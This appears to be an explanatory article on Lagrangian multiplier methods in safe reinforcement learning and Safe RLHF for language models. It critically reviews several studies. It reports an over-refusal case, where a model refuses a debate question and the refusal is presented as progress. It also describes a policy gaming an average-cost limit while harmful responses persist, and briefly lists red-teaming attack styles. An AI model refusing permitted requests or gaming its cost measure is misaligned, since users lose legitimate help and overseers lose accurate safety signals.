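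No method did best in every setting, where the best method is the one with the highest return among those that met the cost limit. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, PID ended above the limit at a cost of 27.47, while the gradient rule ended at 9.06. With a limit of 25, all three methods ended above the limit on PointGoal1, but PID did best on PointCircle1. On the four speed-limit tasks, the gradient rule and PID each did best on two at a limit of 25, and each of the three methods did best on at least one at a limit of 400. Results also varied so much between seeds that a method could meet the limit on average while individual runs violated it.

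The study is weak evidence against PID control because it tried only one setting, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0. In the toy model with a = 1, a K_P this small would shrink the swing by only about 8 percent over a run of 1,750 epochs. Stooke and colleagues used K_P = 0.1 on the original PointGoal1. They also divided costs by ten, so their proportional term was effectively 100 times as strong.

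The small K_I may also explain PID's failure on PointGoal1, by making λ rise too slowly. An excess of 17, close to PID's final excess, would raise λ by only about 3 if it lasted the whole run. λ started at 1, and the best fixed value for that task and limit was 4.67. The gradient rule, by contrast, had a learning rate of 0.035.

Although all the study's runs used gradient-ratio scaling, the best fixed λ still ranged from 0.07 to 7.95 across tasks and limits. Scaling protects a chosen λ against a change of units, but it doesn't make one value right for every task.

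The first version used four navigation tasks and a limit of 25, and concluded that automatic updates could match and sometimes beat the best fixed λ. It also found that PID could reduce oscillation but needed careful tuning. The revision concluded that the best method depends on both the task and the limit, and recommended testing at several limits. This conclusion is the safer guide because a fixed λ did best in one of the added settings. Neither version supports switching to PID without tuning its gains.

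### Remedies proposed in 2026

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to update λ. The rule computes a smooth path from the initial cost to the cost limit d and sets λ according to the gap between measured cost and that path. An observer continually estimates how cost is changing for reasons other than λ, such as noise or the agent's progress on the task, and the rule adjusts λ to cancel that change. If a constant target d replaces the path, the formula becomes a PID rule whose gains depend on one another. ADRC therefore adds to PID the path and a procedure for choosing the observer's gain from cost data.

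With PPO on RacecarGoal, a navigation task for a car-like robot, the violation rate during training was 81 percent for the gradient rule, 72 percent for PID and 47 percent for ADRC, with standard deviations of around 20 points. A run that stays right around its limit will exceed it about half the time because of noise, so 47 percent is compatible with good control. The paper reports cuts of up to 74 percent in violation rate, 89 percent in the size of violations and 67 percent in average cost, but these are best cases. With TD3, a different base algorithm, the violation rate on RacecarGoal fell only from 75 to 71 percent. ADRC still needs tuning. In a separate test with PPO, changing one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20 to 70 percent, which was still below PID's 79 percent.

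PPO-EAL, the method of Ding and colleagues, uses an exact augmented Lagrangian, which subtracts a quadratic penalty from the usual objective:

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (β/2) max(0, J_C − d)²

Here β is the penalty strength, not the gradient ratio. The effective weight on cost becomes λ + β max(0, J_C − d), so the penalty acts like a proportional term that is zero below the limit. "Exact" means that a large enough but finite β preserves the solutions of the constrained problem, at least when λ is near its optimal value. The policy update printed in the paper differs from this objective because it squares the clipped cost-advantage term instead of the measured excess.

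A variant, PPO-EAL-m, also adds a multiple of the latest change in cost to λ at every update. These changes add up to the total change in cost since the start, so apart from the effect of the floor at zero, the correction works as proportional control, although the paper describes it as a derivative-type correction.

Ding and colleagues tested four simulated robot tasks. Ordinary PPO-Lagrangian also met the limits in all four, so the gain was mainly in reward. When a robot arm had to reach for a target pose, PPO-EAL-m earned a reward of 33.69 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 18.66. On a walking task with three limits, the rewards were much closer, at 27.59 and 27.07. The walking results also depended on the random seed. PPO-EAL clearly met all three limits with only one of five seeds, the one used in the main comparison, and PPO-EAL-m did so with two. In 20 trials on a real gear-assembly task, PPO-EAL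 succeeded 80 percent of the time, against 30 percent for PPO without constraints. The researchers did not report a hardware trial of PPO-Lagrangian, so this result can't show that PPO-EAL improves on it.

Some safety requirements apply in every state, not just on average, so they need a λ that varies from state to state. A neural network can supply it, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* why using one makes oscillation worse. Raising λ at a hazard also raises it in similar safe states, and when the policy stops visiting a hazard, further training can erase the penalty there.

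Their method, ALaM, adds a quadratic penalty and changes how the multiplier network is trained. An ordinary gradient step on the network's parameters can change λ at a given state differently than intended. ALaM instead computes the target max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)) for each sampled state and trains the network to match it. F(s) is the expected future cost from state s, and ρ is the penalty strength, which grows while violations remain large.

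On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost. Going back to gradient steps for the network made training oscillate more. The convergence proof assumes that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy, and that each policy step finds the exact optimum. Neural-network training satisfies neither assumption in general. The experiments used soft actor-critic, which reuses old data, so it is unclear how well ALaM would work with PPO. For an ordinary limit on average cost, a single λ with a proportional term is much simpler to try first.

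| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and λ swing a quarter-cycle apart | λ accumulates past violations | Add a proportional term |
| Cost overshoots the limit, then settles | λ starts to rise too late | Add a derivative term, with smoothing |
| Cost is steady, but λ jumps between extremes and return is low | η is too high | Lower η and add a proportional term |
| λ is still climbing at the end and cost is above the limit | η or K_I is too low | Raise it, or train for longer |
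| Settings fail after a change in reward scale | The correct λ has changed with the scale | Use gradient-ratio scaling |
| The average meets the limit, but some seeds do not | Runs vary widely | Train with a lower limit and check each seed |

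## How Safe RLHF applies the method to language models

A stable λ does not help if the cost function measures the wrong thing, and the right cost is especially hard to write down for language. In 2019, Ray and colleagues gave as one example of a safety requirement that a question-answering system should not mislead people about medical emergencies. Nobody can write a formula that detects every misleading answer, so the cost has to be learned from human judgments, as Ray and colleagues also suggested.

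A group at Peking University applied PPO-Lagrangian to language models in 2023 by modifying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and PPO trains a language model to write responses that score well. In July, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) released *BeaverTails*, a dataset with separate judgments of help and harm, and used it for a first PPO-Lagrangian run. In October, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) described the full method in *Safe RLHF*. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one response.

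### Separate labels for help and harm

For BeaverTails, annotators first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm. They labeled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Accurate instructions for making an illegal drug would rank high for helpfulness but low for harmlessness.

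Annotators agree more often when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. In Dai and colleagues' data, they agreed on 69.00 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53 percent of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65 percent when giving one overall preference. The improvement is modest, since two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, agreement was 81.68 percent on whether a response was safe but only 60.91 percent on which response was less harmful. Ji and colleagues also warn that their 70 annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. A cost learned from such labels avoids one designer's mistakes but inherits the annotators' disagreements and shared blind spots.

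### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model R learns from pairs in which annotators preferred response y_w to response y_l. Its loss for each pair is

−log σ(R(y_w) − R(y_l)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This loss depends only on differences, so adding 5 to every reward would change nothing. That is harmless for a quantity to maximize, but it would make a cost limit meaningless, because nobody could tell whether a cost of 0 was safe.

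The cost model C therefore has a second part in its loss. With y_w now standing for the more harmful response, the loss is

−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(y_l)),

where s is +1 for a response that annotators labeled harmful and −1 for one they labeled harmless. The last two terms push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. For example, a harmful response adds about 0.13 to the loss through its label if its cost is 2, and about 2.13 if its cost is −2. Dai and colleagues interpret zero as the cost of an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and harmful.

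In Safe RLHF, zero is the only cost value that marks the boundary between safe and harmful responses. A limit of 25 in Safety Gym meant 25 unsafe steps, which a person could count, but an average cost of −3 in Safe RLHF doesn't correspond to any particular number of harmful responses. A limit chosen for one cost model also doesn't carry over to another.

The border between safe and harmful responses is also imprecise. The first cost model classified 95.62 percent of test responses correctly as safe or harmful, but the models for the second and third rounds of training were correct on only 84.54 and 85.88 percent. A policy can therefore satisfy the limit under such a model and still give some responses that people would call harmful.

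Training the cost model on rankings seems to help. Ji and colleagues compared their cost model with an ensemble of 14 classifiers, one per harm category, using PPO-Lagrangian in both cases. GPT-4 judged the model trained with the learned cost less harmful than the original model in 82.57 percent of comparisons. The figure was 64.50 percent when the cost was the highest classifier probability and 59.07 percent when it was the average. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of rankings, because classifier probabilities never fall below zero, which also changes the scale on which λ operates.

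### The policy step for text

The reward and cost models score only complete responses, so both scores arrive at the last token, and two critics estimate how much each earlier token contributed. Safe RLHF also applies a KL penalty at every token to discourage the policy from drifting from a reference model, which is the language model as it was at the start of the current round. The penalty keeps the policy from producing strange text that exploits errors in the reward and cost models. Because the reference model changes between rounds, the penalty doesn't bound the total drift over all three rounds.

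Dai and colleagues divide the penalty between the two signals. Let k be the log of the ratio between the new and the reference probability of a token, and let β be the penalty's strength. They subtract (β/2)k from the reward r and add (β/2)k to the cost c. The usual combination then gives

(r − λc)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)k,

so the penalty has the same weight at every λ. With β = 0.1, as in their runs, that weight is 0.05. Had they charged the whole penalty to the reward, its weight would have fallen from 0.05 at λ = 1 to 0.01 at λ = 9, and the policy would have had most freedom to drift when λ was high.

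Safe RLHF clips the reward and cost terms separately. PPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, which is the conservative choice for a quantity the policy maximizes. The paper's printed equations apply the same rule to cost, but they should take the larger value because the policy minimizes cost.

For a token with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, at λ = 1 and with the paper's clip range of 0.1, combining the advantages before clipping, as OmniSafe does, gives −0.5. The incentive to make the token less likely then ends once its probability has fallen by 10 percent. Under the printed equations, the incentive continues below this point, and only the KL penalty counteracts it. Anyone reproducing the method should check the order of these operations in the training code rather than rely on the equations.

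The policy step also includes ordinary training on Alpaca's instruction data to preserve general abilities. The weight on this training fell from 8 in the first round to 1 in the third.

### How quickly λ can recover

The multiplier step works on the logarithm of λ. With Δ for the expected cost minus the limit (the paper calls this excess J_C), the update is

ln λ ← ln λ + αλΔ,

where α is the multiplier learning rate. A moving average of recent cost-model scores supplies the estimate of expected cost. The extra factor λ appears because the algorithm takes the gradient with respect to ln λ instead of λ. It makes λ change quickly when it is large and slowly when it is small.

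With α = 0.04 and an excess of 2, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.083, from 0.1 to only 0.1008, and from 10 to 22.3. If the excess stayed at 2, λ would take about 114 updates to climb from 0.1 back to 1, compared with 12 plain gradient steps using the same α.

A multiplier that has decayed during a long safe period therefore rises slowly when harmful responses return, for instance because the prompts have changed. Resetting λ at the start of each round, as Dai and colleagues did, limits the problem, but it can still occur within a round. A lower bound on λ would help, but it would penalize cost even when cost is below the limit. Another option is to drop the factor λ from the update, so that an excess of 2 raises λ by 8.3 percent whatever its current value.

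| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier learning rate α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The paper writes the limit as −d, so a limit of −3 corresponds to d = 3 in its notation.

### What the 2023 results can be credited to

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gave harmful responses to 53.08 percent of their evaluation prompts. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the figure was 2.45 percent, according to human annotators. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo score was 363.86 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 237.98 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89 percent of comparisons on helpfulness and 80 percent on harmlessness. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness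 and 268.31 for harmlessness.

Several things besides the multiplier changed between the first model and the last. In every round the researchers collected new responses, had people label them, and trained new reward and cost models. They tightened the limit after the first round. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model themselves and added the successful prompts to the training data. In some attacks they asked the model to play a role or to argue for something harmful, and in others they hid a harmful instruction among harmless ones. The researchers credit this red-teaming with making the models more harmless. They did not run all three rounds with a fixed weight, so it is unknown how much of the fall from 53.08 to 2.45 percent is due to λ.

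For more direct evidence, the researchers compared Safe RLHF with training on the fixed-weight reward R − νC, using seven values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca-7B. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

This comparison supports the learned multiplier, but the tested weights leave wide gaps, and a fixed weight between 0.5 and 1 or between 1 and 2 might have done better. The fixed-weight formula also lacks the division by 1 + ν, so a large ν makes the KL penalty weak relative to the rest of the objective. Part of Safe RLHF's advantage over large fixed weights may therefore come from its normalization rather than its ability to adjust λ.

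The harmlessness gains also include refusals that some users would not want. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, the second-round model answered and the third-round model refused. *Safe RLHF* presents the refusal as progress, but a student preparing for a debate might want an answer. The method covers only single exchanges, so it does not address harm that builds up over a conversation.

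### A safe average can hide harmful responses

Dai and colleagues first state their goal as a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Because that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limit the average cost instead.

The two goals can differ greatly. Suppose 90 of 100 responses have a cost of −2 and the other 10 have a cost of +10. The average is −0.8, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though one response in ten is harmful. It would fail a limit of −3, but if the 90 safe responses had a cost of −5, the average would be −3.5 and the model would pass with the same 10 harmful responses. The policy can thus lower its average cost by making safe answers still safer, perhaps with more emphatic refusals, without fixing any harmful ones.

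Safe RLHF limits the average cost across responses, so very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, 2024) call this "safety compensation" and show that it happens in practice. On their test set, the published first-round Safe RLHF model had an average cost of −12.50, far below its limit of 0, yet 9.4 percent of its responses exceeded the limit. When they trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF themselves, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training.

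RePO replaces the cost C with max(0, C), so safe responses can't offset harmful ones in the average. A response contributes its reward to the policy step and, if its cost is above zero, also its cost multiplied by the penalty weight. That weight grows by a multiple of the average of max(0, C), so it never falls.

| Starting model | Method | Change in average reward | Average cost | Responses with cost at or below 0 | Responses GPT-4 rated safe |
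|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO did better on every measure, but the table makes the changed constraint look more effective than it was. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF entry is the first-round model, not the third-round one that produced the 2.45 percent figure. For Llama-3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues trained both models themselves, but they gave RePO's policy 2.5 times the learning rate and scaled its reward term down to a twentieth. They also kept Safe RLHF's λ at 1 or above. Because the average cost was so far below the limit, λ was probably at that minimum by the end of training, and the baseline would then have been nearly the same as using a fixed weight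 of 1.

RePO also requires someone to set a maximum penalty weight, a choice the multiplier was supposed to remove. The weight rises as long as any response scores above zero, so a long run ends at that maximum, which was 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama-3.2-3B. Certifiable Safe RLHF (2025) uses a fixed penalty from the start, relying on the theory that a large enough penalty on violations can enforce the constraint. This avoids an unstable λ, but someone still has to find a penalty that is large enough without outweighing the reward.

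Other proposals keep a constraint on the whole distribution but make it stricter. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, summarize two from their group. HC-RLHF requires statistical confidence that the model is safe, which guards against an average that met the limit by luck. Because it still tests an average, safe responses can offset harmful ones. RAD instead constrains the whole distribution of costs, so it can account for rare but severe failures that an average misses.

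### Choosing λ without retraining

Retraining a language model for every new limit takes a lot of compute. LARA, the main proposal of Chittepu and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and uses λ only to choose among its responses. In the simplest version, the model generates 20 responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest R − λC.

LARA finds λ using a sample of prompts and responses, here 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. For a given λ, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by exp((R − λC)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Reweighting the sampled responses in this way gives an estimate of the expected cost at any λ. Since that cost never increases as λ rises, a binary search can find the λ at which it meets the limit. This avoids alternating updates and the oscillation they can cause.

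The same calculation shows how λ depends on the limit. For Llama-3.2-3B, a limit of −3 needed no penalty. A limit of −4 required λ = 0.605, −4.25 required 1.662 and −4.5 required 17.373, while no λ could reach −5. A multiplier that keeps rising in training may therefore mean that the limit is close to or beyond what the model can achieve, and a higher learning rate will not fix that. The researchers set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, another small model, so a limit means little without the model and cost scores behind it.

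Chittepu and colleagues retrained Llama-3.2-3B with Safe RLHF as a baseline for LARA. Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method they tested, including SafeDPO, which pursues a similar goal with supervised learning. LARA came close to the trained models without changing any weights, but it has to generate many responses for each answer, and its limit still applies only to the average.

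Their study also casts some doubt on evaluations by language models. Across methods, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated reward and cost models. A judge that doesn't clearly separate the two qualities is poorly suited to measuring a trade-off between them. The 2023 comparison with seven fixed weights used GPT-4, an older judge with different instructions, so that comparison may have the same weakness, though this has not been shown.

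### Use since 2023

Safe RLHF-V (2025) extended the approach to models that take images as well as text. In 2026, researchers such as Chittepu and colleagues still use Safe RLHF as a baseline and build on its code and data. Software developers also borrow parts of Safe RLHF other than its multiplier. PaddleNLP's *RLHF*, the documentation of a toolkit for training language models, credits the Safe RLHF code for details of the toolkit's PPO implementation and uses some Safe RLHF data and models in examples. Ordinary RLHF also needs a PPO implementation, data and models, so this borrowing is not evidence that anyone trains a deployed assistant with a learned λ.
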